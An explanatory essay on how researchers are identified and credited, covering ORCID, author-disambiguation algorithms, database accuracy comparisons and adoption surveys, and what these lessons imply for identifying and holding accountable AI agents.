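# Identity, provenance and reputation for AI agents: lessons from identifying researchers

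## What do identity, provenance and reputation mean for a researcher or an AI agent?

Readers, employers and funders use the name on a paper to decide whom to credit for a finding, whom to ask about the data and whom to blame if the data are false. Names are unreliable for this because many researchers share a name and one researcher may publish under several. The ACL Anthology, an online archive of computational linguistics papers, builds each author's page by gathering every paper that carries the same name. *New ORCID iD based author representation* (Post, 2026) reported 121 names in the archive that two people share. That count includes only the cases somebody has already noticed, and the number of ambiguous names has risen sharply in the past few years. The Anthology's maintainers do much of the disambiguation, which means deciding which records with the same or similar names belong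 to the same author, by hand.

One person can also appear under several names. A 2012 BMJ blog post listed the causes: transliteration between alphabets (Tchaikovsky or Chaikovsky), accents that disappear in some fonts, and name changes. According to the post, it can be hard to ensure that "credit or blame goes to the right person" when someone has a common surname and works in a large field such as oncology.

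The same difficulty now arises with AI agents, which are systems, today usually language models, that plan and act with tools over many steps. Some agents write or review research. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of off-the-shelf coding agents a topic and a standing instruction to make progress. Within weeks, the agents had produced paper-length drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Other agents carry out transactions. For example, OpenAI's Operator can compare products in a web browser and buy them (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Infrastructure for AI Agents*).

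An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it, and may also be the principal. If a company asks a travel firm's agent to book its flights, the company is the principal and the travel firm is the operator. The principal delegates by giving the agent limited authority, and the agent may pass part of that authority to another agent, such as one that handles payment. An agent instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own task, memory and tools. Chan and Wei's group compare it to a running program on a computer, since the same software can run many times for different users and behave differently each time.

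### Five questions that people run together

In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) asks why anyone wants to identify agents at all, a question prompted by a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Some people want to settle liability when a purchase goes wrong. Others want to keep malicious traffic out, or to serve legitimate agents more efficiently. These aims need different information, and some may not need identity at all. It helps to separate five questions.

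1. Which entity is this? An identifier is a string that refers to one entity and no other within a system. By itself it proves nothing about that entity. The standard example in research is the ORCID iD, a free 16-digit identifier that a researcher registers and controls, run by the non-profit ORCID.
2. Does it control this account? Authentication means showing that one controls an account, address or key.
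3. Who is it really? Identity verification means checking that the holder of an account is the real person or organisation it claims to be. An assurance level is a graded statement of how strong that check was.
4. What did it do? Attribution means stating who or what gets the credit for a work or an act, or has to answer for it. Provenance is the record of how a work came about: which people, agents, tools and sources took part, and in what order.
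5. How has it behaved before? Reputation is what others conclude from an entity's past conduct. It works only if the entity stays recognisably the same. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many by creating many identities. In whitewashing, a party drops an identity with a bad record and returns under a new one.

Confusing these causes practical problems. Tim Lloyd, who runs an identity-services company and sits on a publishers' working group on the subject, points out that most journals' editorial systems accept an email address as proof of identity. Some send a link, but clicking it "simply proves you control" the address, so the journal may believe it has verified a person when it has only authenticated an account.

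*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) contrasts ORCID with its own proposal on the ground that nobody can reliably verify a claim to a particular ORCID iD. That is fair for an iD that an author types into a form. But a journal can also have the author sign in to ORCID, which confirms that the author controls the iD without establishing who the author is.

As Flanagan notes, knowing which software is making a request helps very little in deciding whether to allow it, and a service can sometimes confirm that an agent has authority to act without learning who granted it.

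### A researcher's paper and an agent's paper

Suppose a cardiologist called Maria Silva submits a paper to a journal. The journal's system sends her to ORCID to sign in and receives her iD, so within a minute it has an identifier and an authenticated account. Verifying that the account is really hers is harder. ORCID requires only a given name, an email address and a password, and does not collect dates of birth, passport numbers or national identity numbers, so anyone could have opened an account in her name. Her hospital can provide better evidence by adding an entry to her record, with her permission, confirming that she works there. An entry added by an organisation rather than by the researcher is called a trust marker.

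Attribution comes from the byline and from the assumption, which Gusev and Bernal Neira find in every publication system, that the author has checked the work and answers for it. The provenance record (who ran the scans, who did the statistics, with what software) is less complete, but Silva can probably reconstruct most of it if an editor asks. Her reputation builds up over decades of papers, corrections and colleagues' opinions. She could register a second ORCID iD with another email address, but it would have no publications and no hospital willing to vouch for it.

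In *Project Rachel*, Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal (2025) created an AI author named Rachel So, an anagram of "e-scholar". They gave So a Google Scholar profile and stated in each paper that So is an AI scientist. Between March and October 2025 they published more than ten papers under the name, using an ordinary web server because journals and preprint servers do not accept AI authors. On 16 August the journal *PeerJ Computer Science* invited So to review a manuscript, apparently without realising that So was software, and the researchers declined. Ten days later a bachelor's thesis cited one of the papers.

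The three researchers made sure that nobody else in the field published as Rachel So, so the name is a unique identifier, but it is not clear what it identifies. The first papers came from a script that queried ScholarQA, a system for summarising scientific literature. Later ones came from an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 4.5, with different tools. The name and profile stayed the same while the system behind them changed completely. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes between the things an agent's identifier might refer to: a trained model, a configured agent, a running process, or a grant of authority from a human or organisation. The name "Rachel So" does not refer to any one of these for long.

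Authentication would show only that someone controls So's accounts, and that person is a human researcher. But an agent can hold its own key. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes that each agent's identifier be a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of its public key, and that the agent sign every request with the matching private key. In the proposal's simulation, this check stopped every attack by an outsider without credentials, compared with 20 per cent with no defence. The check cannot distinguish an agent from a copy that holds the same key. Otsuka and colleagues stress that people can copy keys and model files indefinitely, with no cryptographic difference between the copies.

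The question of who So "really" is can mean two things. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses "thin" identity for the link between an agent's action and a responsible human, and "thick" identity for the sorting of agents themselves into lasting units with coherent goals. Anyone who reads *Project Rachel* can easily establish So's thin identity, since the three humans signed it and gave their ORCID iDs. The *PeerJ* editor apparently didn't have this information. There is no agreed answer to the question of So's thick identity. There is no birth registry to check, and nobody has settled whether the script and the agent that replaced it count as one author.

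Credit for one of So's papers could go to the model, the company that trained it, the makers of the search tools or the people who chose the topics and wrote the prompts. Responsibility is a narrower question, about who can answer for the work. Monperrus and colleagues concede that an AI system cannot bear professional consequences for a false result, so the author named on So's papers cannot answer for them. A human signature does not always solve this problem. Gusev and Bernal Neira signed for their swarms' output and estimate that fully reviewing it would take them months. Outside publishing, there may be no link to a responsible person at all. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) treats tracing an agent back to its owner as a new problem, whether or not the owner is trying to hide.

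Reputation is the least reliable of the three. The citation and the invitation were attached to So's name, not to a particular system, and a reader who trusts So's later papers because of the earlier ones is relying on a different system's record. If the early papers had been bad, the researchers could have escaped that record by creating a new name and profile page. They could also have created fifty such identities that cited one another.

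An agent that buys things raises the same questions with money at stake. Flanagan asks who is responsible if an agent exceeds the budget for a trip. A hotel taking the booking needs to know that somebody solvent approved the purchase, but has little use for the agent's history. A verifiable credential could show this approval. It is a digitally signed statement about an entity that others can check without asking the issuer each time. A company might sign one stating that a given agent may spend up to €500 on travel before Friday. If the agent's key leaks on Wednesday, the company needs revocation, which means withdrawing an identifier, credential or grant of authority so that others stop accepting it.

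### From library catalogues to agent identifiers

Librarians dealt with ambiguous names long before publishers did. Their authority files fix a standard form of each author's name for use across a catalogue. In a history of its first decade, ORCID (2022) explains that these files leave out people who have published only in journals, so ISNI, an identifier standard that grew partly out of the files, did not suit research. The main dates since then are as follows.

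- 1964: Eugene Garfield creates the citation index that later becomes the basis of the Web of Science database.
- January 2008: Thomson Reuters, by then the database's owner, releases ResearcherID. Some researchers are reluctant to let their identity depend on a company. EDUCAUSE Review's *Open Researcher & Contributor ID (ORCID)* adds that rival schemes lacked money, or used algorithms that could give one person several identifiers.
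- November 2009: people from 21 organisations meet in Boston to discuss a shared identifier. ORCID incorporates the following August.
- 16 October 2012: ORCID opens its registry. ORCID (2012) counted 31,000 registered users by 30 November.
- Late 2023: STM, an international association of publishers, convenes a group on researcher identity. It publishes a report in October 2024 and a proposed verification framework in March 2025.
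- 2024: Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose identifiers for individual instances of AI systems. In January 2025 Chan, Wei and colleagues extend the idea to binding agents to legal identities and certifying their properties.
- February 2026: the US standards institute NIST publishes a concept paper on agent identity, without guidance on implementation.
- August 2026: *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes infrastructure for identifying agents as increasingly important. The same month, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the intelligence official Doug Cossa says that the US government has no unified system for establishing agents' identity.
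- September 2026: GLEIF, the foundation behind a global identifier for companies, publishes a paper on tying agents that make payments to verified organisations, which McConvey (2026), in *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent*, reports.
- November 2026: *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* appears. The specifications that Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* presents, which tie agents to internet domain names, are still drafts. IETF working groups are still debating whether an identifier should refer to a piece of software or to one running instance of it.

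### Few people, many agents

The scholarly systems developed around people, who are few and long-lived, and whom institutions can punish. If a university dismisses Silva, she remains the same identifiable person. Agents can be numerous, short-lived and replaceable. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies that found 144 of them for every human one, although that category includes ordinary automated software as well as AI agents. Arbel and colleagues estimate that starting a new instance of a model is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity. They consider this central to deterrence, because penalizing the wrong agent deters nobody.

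Researchers and agents do differ, but less sharply than it seems. Lloyd points out that paper mills, businesses that produce fraudulent research in bulk, create email identities at almost no cost, so journals have for some time faced accounts as plentiful and disposable as any agent. Most agents also have a person or company behind them that lasts as long as any author and has as much to lose. The lessons of publishing, including those from its failures, should carry over fairly well to a system that identifies this owner. I would expect much less to carry over to a system that identifies the agent itself, since no journal has had to deal with an author who runs as a thousand copies.

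## How are scholarly works tied to the right author?

Research databases connect papers to people in two ways. Some use an algorithm to group papers by their likely author, based on names, co-authors, affiliations, topics and citations. Scopus, a citation database owned by the publisher Elsevier, assigns its Author IDs this way, as do the free indexes OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. These groupings can cover every author, including those who died before identifiers existed, but they are guesses. The second way is ORCID, where researchers register once and then attach their iD to their own work. Its records come from people who know which papers they wrote, but exist only for those who registered. Many databases now combine the two methods, so errors in one can spread to the other.

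### How an algorithm groups papers

Researchers have tested Author-ity2009 more often than most systems that match papers to authors. It covers MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical papers, and sorted 61.7 million author names on 18.6 million papers. *ORCID-linked labeled data for evaluating author name disambiguation at scale* (Kim and Owen-Smith, 2021) describes the steps.

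1. Blocking. Comparing every name with every other would take nearly two quadrillion comparisons. The system therefore puts names with the same surname and first initial into a block and compares only within blocks. "Wang, Jing" and "Wang, J." share a block, while "Wong, J." goes elsewhere. More than a third of the blocks contain a single name, and the largest contains 25,917.
2. Scoring pairs. For each pair of names in a block, the system calculates how similar the two papers are. It looks at middle initials, shared co-authors, affiliations and the subject headings that librarians give each paper. Two J. Wang papers on heart rhythm from the same hospital get a high score. A heart paper and a soil chemistry paper with no co-author in common get a low one.
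3. Clustering. The system starts with every paper on its own and keeps joining the groups that most probably share an author, until no further join is probable enough. Each remaining group becomes one author with one identifier.

Clustering is necessary because the pair scores can contradict each other. Paper 1 may resemble paper 2, and paper 2 may resemble paper 3, even though papers 1 and 3 have nothing in common. One wrong link during clustering can merge the entire publication records of two researchers.

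Blocking also causes errors that no later step can repair, because the system never compares an author's papers if they land in different blocks. Kim and Owen-Smith found that about 5 per cent of the 245,755 authors they checked had papers split in this way. In most of these cases, MEDLINE had recorded the surname in more than one way, so that Wagner Luiz do Prado appeared under both "Prado" and "do Prado". Sometimes the first initial changed, or the given name and surname swapped places, which turns Wei Wang into both "Wang, W." and "Wei, W."

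### Merging and splitting

An algorithm can merge two people into one profile or split one person across several. Suppose author A has written six papers and author B four, all signed J. Wang. The usual test counts pairs of papers. A's papers form 15 pairs and B's form 6, so 21 pairs share an author.

Precision is the share of the algorithm's pairs that are right. Recall is the share of the 21 true pairs that the algorithm found.

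| Result | Pairs the algorithm made | Right pairs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten papers in one cluster | 45 | 21 | 47% | 100% |
| A split into 3 and 3, B intact | 12 | 12 | 100% | 57% |

Counting pairs gives prolific authors a lot of weight. Splitting A's six papers in half loses 9 pairs, but splitting another author's 60 papers in half loses 900. *A precision-driven evaluation protocol for author name disambiguation* (Cappelli, Colavizza and Peroni, 2026) therefore also uses a measure called B³ (B-cubed), which scores each paper separately and takes the average. In the merged cluster, six of the ten papers are A's and four are B's, so each of A's papers has a precision of 60 per cent and each of B's has 40 per cent. The average precision is 52 per cent. When the algorithm splits A's papers in half, each of them is grouped with only half of A's work and has a recall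 of 50 per cent. B's papers are all still together and have a recall of 100 per cent, so the average recall is 70 per cent.

Evaluators often combine precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean. For the pairs in the table, F1 is 64 per cent for the merged result and 73 per cent for the split one. A reader can't tell from either score whether the algorithm merged different people or split one person, and the two errors have different consequences. Cappelli and colleagues consider merging the worse error in most uses, because it puts false entries in someone's profile that are difficult to remove. Porter (2026), in *What It Costs to Trust a Source*, adds that merging is harder to notice. Researchers tend to spot a missing paper eventually, but a profile that includes a stranger's papers looks like that of a productive person who changed fields.

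Splitting one author's papers across several profiles can be just as harmful as merging two authors into one when the aim is to catch fraud. *Identifying Fabricated Networks within Authorship-for-Sale Enterprises* (2024) looks for groups of authors who have bought places on papers. If a database has merged an honest researcher with a dishonest namesake, the honest one comes under suspicion. A dishonest author with several profiles may escape, because only some of their papers appear in the suspicious group.

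### How accurate are these systems?

Kim and Owen-Smith matched 3 million of the names in Author-ity2009 to ORCID records, which they treated as correct. Author-ity2009 had a B³ precision of 0.99, compared with 0.93 for treating everyone with the same surname and initials as one person, and 0.84 for using only the surname and first initial. First-initial matching had better recall, as expected, because it rarely splits one person into several. These figures cover papers published up to 2009, and Author-ity2009's designers preferred splitting people to merging them.

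Porter's figures, from October 2026, are much less favorable. Many universities keep their own lists of their staff's publications, and the researcher or a colleague normally confirms each entry. Porter compared the lists of 30 institutions with OpenAlex and with Dimensions, a research database from the company Digital Science.

| Measure | OpenAlex | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed papers that the institution had confirmed | 50.4% | 69.6% |
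| Researchers split across several identifiers | 35.1% | 19.6% |
| Identifiers with more than 40 institutions attached | 137,947 | 4,166 |

The identifiers in the last row come from each entire database, and each one almost certainly combines more than one person, since hardly anyone works at 40 institutions. But an unconfirmed paper may well be correctly attributed, because the university may not have recorded it yet. Porter did not audit a sample to see how often that was the reason.

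Porter works for Digital Science, which also owns the software that holds the universities' lists. That software can import papers from Dimensions but not from OpenAlex, and some researchers let it automatically accept everything under their Dimensions identifier. Both features could raise the confirmed share for Dimensions. They cannot explain the gap in institutions per identifier, which is the largest, at about 33 to one, and is measured without the universities' lists. So OpenAlex probably merges more people than Dimensions, but the difference in confirmed papers is a less reliable guide to how much worse it is.

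OpenAlex also keeps splitting researchers across several identifiers as they publish. Porter took researchers whose identifiers had a good record and followed their new papers for a year. OpenAlex credited the same researcher with 79 per cent of the papers that Dimensions had added, while Dimensions did so for 96 per cent of the papers that OpenAlex had added. Most of the papers that OpenAlex missed were in its database, but under an identifier it had only recently created.

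To find unreliable matches, Porter looked for researchers who seemed to be their own co-authors. If two identifiers that supposedly belong to one person appear on the same paper, at least one of them must belong to somebody else. About 2 per cent of the researchers matched to OpenAlex failed this check, and OpenAlex listed an average of 647 works for each of them, against 91 for everyone else. The check relies on the fact that a person can sign a paper only once, so it would not work for AI agents, because two copies of the same agent can contribute to one paper.

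Errors in individual profiles can be large. *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the database, found the work of the Nobel Prize-winning economist Claudia Goldin split across three profiles, even though OpenAlex's homepage suggested her name as an example search. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found an OpenAlex profile under the name Xiaohong Chen with 19,030 publications, equivalent to one person publishing a paper every day for 52 years.

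Chinese names cause particular trouble because many people share them, and more still share them once a journal has put them into the Latin alphabet and shortened the given name to an initial. Kim and Owen-Smith found that matching on initials merged Chinese, Korean, Japanese, Indian and Hispanic authors especially often. Author-ity2009 largely avoided this, with a precision above 0.99 for every group of names. Its recall was lower for Chinese, Korean and Japanese names than for French or Italian ones, so it split those authors more. (English names also did badly on recall, so the pattern is not simply one of Western names against Asian ones.)

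The bias may be larger than these results suggest, because the tests include few of the hardest cases. Asian names, and the very large blocks they tend to produce, are less common in Kim and Owen-Smith's ORCID sample than in MEDLINE as a whole. Of Porter's 30 institutions, 28 are in mainly English-speaking research systems. *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (2025) did look at scholars in China, and found 87 with several OpenAlex identifiers and 72 with none.

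### How ORCID works

A registry avoids the guessing if authors use it. Take-up has been weakest in Asia, although *Tracking researchers and their outputs* (Youtie, Carley and colleagues, 2017) describes the need there as perhaps the greatest. Maria Silva, the cardiologist from the earlier example, would go through these stages.

When Silva registers, ORCID searches its registry for a matching record and, if it finds one, asks her whether it is hers. ORCID used to let universities create records for their staff but no longer does, so she has to create her own.

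ORCID then assigns her a random number that contains nothing that could change during her career, such as her country, employer or field. *Structure of the ORCID Identifier* (Bilder, 2010) set out the format, and later versions of the document limited the identifiers to a block of numbers that ISNI would not use. The last character is a check digit, which lets a computer detect typing errors without looking up the number.

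Take the iD 0000-0002-1825-0097. To calculate its check digit, start with a total of 0. For each of the first 15 digits in turn, add the digit to the total and double the result. The seven zeros at the beginning leave the total at 0, and the rest goes as follows:

- Add 2 and double: 4
- Add 1 and double: 10
- Add 8 and double: 36
- Add 2 and double: 76
- Add 5 and double: 162
- Add 0 and double: 324
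- Add 0 and double: 648
- Add 9 and double: 1,314

Dividing 1,314 by 11 leaves a remainder of 5. Subtracting this from 12 gives 7, which is the last digit of the iD. (If the answer is 10, the iD ends in X. If it is 11 or 12, the iD ends in 0 or 1.)

If Silva types 1852 instead of 1825, the total becomes 1,362, the remainder is 9 and the check digit should be 3. The iD ends in 7, so the computer rejects it. The method catches every error in a single digit and every swap of two neighbouring digits that differ. Neither mistake can change the total by a multiple of 11, because 11 is a prime number larger than any digit.

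A correct check digit doesn't show who holds an ORCID iD, or whether anyone does. About one in eleven random 16-digit numbers would pass the check. Baglioni, Manghi and colleagues (2021), in *We Can Make a Better Use of ORCID*, found an article that gave an author's iD as 0000-0001-2345-6754, which has a correct check digit but matched no existing record.

### How an iD gets into a paper's metadata

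A journal can avoid typing errors by having Silva sign in to ORCID. ORCID requires this wherever a system can collect the iD directly from its holder. Signing in uses OAuth, a common standard that lets a person give one website limited access to an account on another without sharing a password.

1. Silva clicks an ORCID button on the journal's submission page, which takes her to ORCID's own site.
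2. She signs in there and sees what the journal is asking to do.
3. If she agrees, ORCID sends her back to the journal with an authorisation code.
4. The journal's system exchanges the code for an access token, a string of characters that works like a key to her record.
5. The journal stores the token with her iD, as evidence that she signed in.

Any organisation can ask to read an iD in this way, but only ORCID's paying members can ask for permission to add or change entries. The token lasts about 20 years unless Silva withdraws it. Being able to withdraw it gives her more control than most people have over data about themselves, though she would need to remember, perhaps decades later, which organisations she had authorised.

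When the journal publishes the article, it sends a description, with Silva's iD next to her name, to Crossref, an agency that registers permanent links (DOIs) for publications. Crossref can also add the article to her ORCID record if she agrees when asked by email. Databases that read Crossref's data can credit her without comparing co-authors or affiliations. Porter reckons that a researcher who has an iD on every paper, and whose university accepts it, has almost no checking or data entry left to do.

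Even after Silva has signed in, the journal's system still has to match her iD to the right name on the manuscript, and this is a weak point in the process. Porter (2022) analysed Crossref's data in *Measuring Research Information Citizenship Across ORCID Practice* and found that publishers sometimes attached an iD to the wrong co-author. This happened in just over 0.7 per cent of the records for 2018 and about 0.5 per cent of those for 2020, and both figures are probably too low. Porter's 2021 preprint of the same study attributes the problem to submission systems that take the author list as free text, so that someone has to match the iDs to the names afterwards.

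Porter corrected the errors by comparing the name on each ORCID record with the names on the paper. Porter acknowledges that this works less well for people who changed their name on marriage and people whose names are very short or use a non-Latin script, who are among those ORCID was supposed to help.

### Duplicate and misused iDs

Baglioni and colleagues work on a large database that collects publication records from more than 96,000 sources, which allowed them to compare what ORCID records contain with how others use the iDs. They identified five kinds of misuse:

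- Fake records, which people with no connection to research create, mostly to advertise other websites. The team could not count these.
- Duplicates, where one person has two or more iDs. They affected 0.1 per cent of live profiles, meaning records with at least one publication.
- Records that stand for a journal or an institute, with the works of many different authors in them. The team put these at 0.00005 per cent of live profiles.
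- iDs that do not exist, usually because somebody mistyped a digit or left one out. These made up 0.3 per cent of the iDs that other services had recorded.
- iDs that belong to someone else. About 0.5 per cent of live profiles had been attached to the wrong person at least once.

The team describes the figures as lower bounds, and some of them must be far too low. In July 2021, about 3.9 million ORCID records had a linked publication. If only 0.00005 per cent of those represented journals or institutes, there would be about two such records, but the paper names six. The method also detects duplicates only if two records have the same name and list the same publication, so it misses anyone who put their early papers under one iD and their later papers under another.

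Many duplicate ORCID iDs are innocent mistakes. Some universities gave iDs to new employees, who then registered again themselves. ORCID does not delete the spare iD, since papers may already cite it. Instead, the owner signs in to the main record and enters the duplicate's login details (Victoria University, *What steps should I take to remove additional ORCID accounts?*). ORCID then erases the data in the duplicate and redirects its number to the main record. This works only if the owner wants to merge the records. Paper mills, which sometimes register a new iD for every paper, have no reason to do so.

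Wrong iDs get into metadata mainly where people can type them. In 2021, Baglioni and colleagues found that the data repositories Zenodo and Figshare, with around 4 million items between them, let depositors enter an iD by hand. Most of the roughly 1,000 university archives that use the DSpace software did too.

### How errors spread between ORCID and the algorithms

Errors in ORCID data also affect the algorithms, partly because researchers use ORCID to test them. *LAGOS-AND* (2021), a large test set that takes its correct answers from ORCID, reports that some people have swapped their first name and surname and that others probably have undetected duplicate iDs. If one author has two iDs, the test set counts two authors, and an algorithm that correctly groups all the papers together gets a lower score.

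Databases also use ORCID data to group papers by author, but they get it in different ways. According to Porter's 2026 study, Dimensions compares its author groups with the publication lists in ORCID records, so a researcher who corrects an ORCID record also improves Dimensions. OpenAlex mainly takes iDs from each paper's metadata, including Crossref's, and does not read the publication lists in ORCID. If a publisher has attached Silva's iD to her co-author, OpenAlex will still have the publisher's version after she corrects her ORCID record.

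*Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transport research, used iDs to merge profiles in several thousand cases where OpenAlex had split one author into two or more. But OpenAlex had also created some small extra profiles that combined an established researcher's name and institution with the wrong iD, so matching by iD could not merge these with the researcher's main profile. A check of prolific authors with the same name found 164 possible cases.

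Researchers can ask OpenAlex to fix a profile, although a later run of the algorithm may undo the correction. Over two years, people sent 801 submissions through its old correction form, which led to about 10,300 changes. Even if each change had applied to a different one of the 137,947 identifiers with more than 40 institutions, over nine in ten of those identifiers would have been left unchanged.

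## Why did some researchers adopt ORCID and others not?

Few studies have asked researchers why they did or didn't register an ORCID iD. Porter (2025), in *Understanding ORCID adoption among academic researchers*, put the question to professors in the United States. (Stephen Porter, who studies education at North Carolina State University, is not the Simon Porter of Digital Science who compared OpenAlex with Dimensions.)

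### A survey of US professors

In late 2020, Stephen Porter's team randomly selected 100 public research universities and filed a public records request with each for a list of its tenured and tenure-track professors. Thirty-one universities supplied a list. In spring 2021, the team emailed a survey to the roughly 24,000 people on these lists, and 3,968 (16 per cent) responded.

Of those who answered, 72 per cent said they had an ORCID iD, 19 per cent said they had none and 9 per cent were not sure. Rates varied enormously between fields:

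| Field | Have an ORCID iD |
|---|---|
| Biological and biomedical sciences | 93% |
| Physical sciences | 91% |
| Engineering | 85% |
| Mathematics and statistics | 75% |
| Social sciences | 70% |
| Computer and information sciences | 69% |
| History | 32% |
| English language and literature | 24% |
| Visual and performing arts | 17% |

Journals probably account for much of this pattern. Since 2016, more than 100 major publishers have committed to requiring iDs. A biologist can hardly avoid them all, but a sculptor, or a historian who mainly writes books, may never come across the requirement. Among professors with an iD, 42 per cent first heard of ORCID when submitting a paper, 10 per cent when reviewing one, and only 6 per cent through a grant application.

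The team also asked people with an iD why they had registered, and let them give several reasons. Of the 2,870 people who had one, 1,135 (40 per cent) named a journal's requirement for submitting an article, the most common reason, and 976 (34 per cent) named professional benefit. The team reported lower figures of 29 and 25 per cent, apparently because it calculated them as shares of all 3,968 respondents, including those without an iD. Its figures for a grant requirement (9 per cent) and a journal's requirement for reviewers (8 per cent) seem too low for the same reason.

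Many people registered because they expected to gain something, but few were enthusiastic about the benefits. The one they rated highest was letting others find their research, and only 32 per cent called it moderately or very beneficial.

Most of the people without an ORCID iD had never heard of ORCID (501 of 734). Among the 233 who knew about it but hadn't registered, 42 per cent saw no benefit, 20 per cent felt too far along in their careers to need it and 16 per cent said their field did not require it. A few explained that nobody else had their name. Some researchers object to ORCID as a form of surveillance, and one respondent called it "Orwellian", but only 12 per cent of the 233 cited privacy, which is 28 people out of nearly 4,000 respondents.

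Career stage mattered too. Some 80 per cent of assistant professors, who are mostly still working towards tenure, had an iD, compared with 67 per cent of associate professors and 71 per cent of full professors. Men and women had similar rates. At Spain's national research council, by contrast, *Mapping Scholarly Identities* found that men and permanent staff were more likely to register and to complete their records. In the US survey, 64 per cent of Black professors had an iD, compared with 72 to 78 per cent in every other group.

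### How reliable is the 72 per cent?

Only 16 per cent of the people surveyed responded, so the true share with an ORCID iD depends heavily on those who didn't. Respondents closely matched the full lists by field and fairly closely by rank, although assistant professors made up 32 per cent of respondents and 26 per cent of the lists. People with an iD may still have been more willing to answer. If only half of the non-respondents had one, the true share would be about 54 per cent.

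Librarians at Washington University in St. Louis instead searched for an iD for every member of the medical faculty, as Becker Medical Library's *ORCID Adoption and WashU Medicine* describes. In October 2022 they found one for 41 per cent. In Stephen Porter's survey, more than a year earlier, 85 per cent of respondents in the health professions said they had one. The two groups differ, since the medical school belongs to a private university and some of its staff publish little. The librarians also counted any iD they could not verify as missing. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that 72 per cent was too high for American professors in general.

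The survey is also out of date on grant requirements. A White House memo in August 2022 led to a series of requirements that researchers with federal grants have a persistent identifier, such as an ORCID iD. By October 2025, the proportion of medical faculty at Washington University with an iD had risen to 67.5 per cent. Grant requirements would probably rank higher among the reasons for registering if someone repeated the survey today. The survey also left out doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers, private universities and every other country.

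### Earlier rates and national requirements

Earlier studies listed by Porter found much lower rates, from 3 per cent at the University of Bergen in Norway (published in 2015) to 42 per cent at institutions around Toulouse in France (2022). The average across nine studies was 21 per cent.

These figures do not form a clear trend because the studies counted different things. Some included research support staff as well as academics. The 26 per cent from Youtie and colleagues is the proportion of Web of Science articles with at least one iD, not of researchers. *Discovering Scholarly Orphans Using ORCID* (2017) got 8.9 per cent by dividing the 112,577 ORCID records whose latest affiliation was a US institution by the total number of American researchers. This method misses anyone who registered without entering an affiliation, and in 2016 most ORCID records had none.

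National requirements seem to make a large difference. Portugal's science funder began requiring an iD in 2014, and a later study found that 90 per cent of arts and humanities staff at the University of Porto had one. The comparable American figures are 32 per cent in history and 24 per cent in English, which may be low more because nobody asks these scholars for an iD than because of the nature of their work. Italy, where research foundations introduced similar requirements, reached 80 per cent.

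ORCID counted 10.65 million yearly active researchers and 1,518 member organisations in December 2025. These counts can't be converted into an adoption rate because nobody knows exactly how many people ought to have an iD. The total number of records is even less helpful. ORCID (2025) reported 21,046,010 records in the 2024 edition of its public data file, more than double the 8.9 million full-time equivalent researchers that UNESCO reported for 2018. Plenty of researchers still have no iD, so many of the records must belong to students, people who have left research, part-time researchers or people who registered twice.

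### Registered but empty

Many people who register with ORCID never add anything to their record. In 2016, 2.5 million people had a record, but *Study of ORCID Adoption across Disciplines and Locations* (Dasler, Deane-Pratt and colleagues, 2017) found that fewer than half of the records showed any public information apart from a name and the iD itself. Only 19 per cent listed a publication or other work. By the end of 2018, 24 per cent did.

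According to Porter, 49 per cent of ORCID's active records had publication data in December 2023, 42 per cent had an affiliation and 32 per cent had both. This implies that about 41 per cent had neither. Porter's percentages look much better than those for 2018, partly because they leave out inactive records.

SCImago Lab's *Institution-Asserted ORCID Affiliations as Indicators of Research Performance and Institutional Standing* (2026) counted 8,894,189 records with at least one affiliation in ORCID's 2024 public data file, 42 per cent of the total. Researchers can hide any part of their record, so some of the other 58 per cent may have an affiliation that outsiders cannot see. *What's new at ORCID* (Minihan, 2025) reported 23 million records and 9.6 million yearly active researchers in June 2025, so more than half of all records had no user active within the year.

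ORCID records appear to be far better kept in Spain. *Exploring ORCID adoption and metadata presence in Spain's research landscape* (Arroyo-Machado, Vargas-Quesada and colleagues, 2025) examined 190,455 records of researchers there. It found that 83 per cent listed publications and 73 per cent listed employment details, and it classed 73 per cent as actively maintained.

Part of the difference comes from how the team found these records. Arroyo-Machado and colleagues searched ORCID for records that gave a Spanish affiliation or country, and added people whose last known affiliation in OpenAlex was Spanish. Neither search would find someone in Madrid who registered, entered only a name and never published under the iD. The 83 per cent therefore covers only researchers whose ORCID record or OpenAlex affiliation links them to Spain, and the rate for everyone in Spain who registered must be lower.

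Databases can still attribute papers to Maria Silva if her ORCID record is empty, because they can take her iD from the papers' metadata. But an editor who opens the record to find out who she is will learn nothing from it.

### Who does the work and who gains

Registering takes Silva a few minutes, but she then has to add her older papers, decide which organisations may edit her record and update it when she changes jobs. If she had a rare name, most databases would probably credit her correctly without this work. Her name is common, so she gains more from it, but many other people benefit too. Other researchers called Maria Silva no longer find her papers in their profiles. Her funder can see which articles came from its grant, and her hospital can compile a list of her publications without asking her.

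Whether Silva herself saves any time depends on where she works. *Measuring Research Information Citizenship Across ORCID Practice* points out that researchers usually do the extra work when they submit an article, and save time on grant applications and national research assessments. If her country has no such assessment and her funder still makes her type out her publications, she does the extra work but saves little time.

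The organisations that benefit could do more of this work themselves, but they have added very few of the affiliations. SCImago Lab found 12.9 million affiliations in the 2024 file, of which institutions had added 316,085, or about 2.5 per cent. Researchers had entered almost all the rest. Few funders add data to ORCID records either, according to Minihan, and Portugal's national science funder, FCT, is far ahead of the others. In its plan for 2026 to 2029, ORCID wants a larger proportion of its members to contribute data, "not just consuming it".

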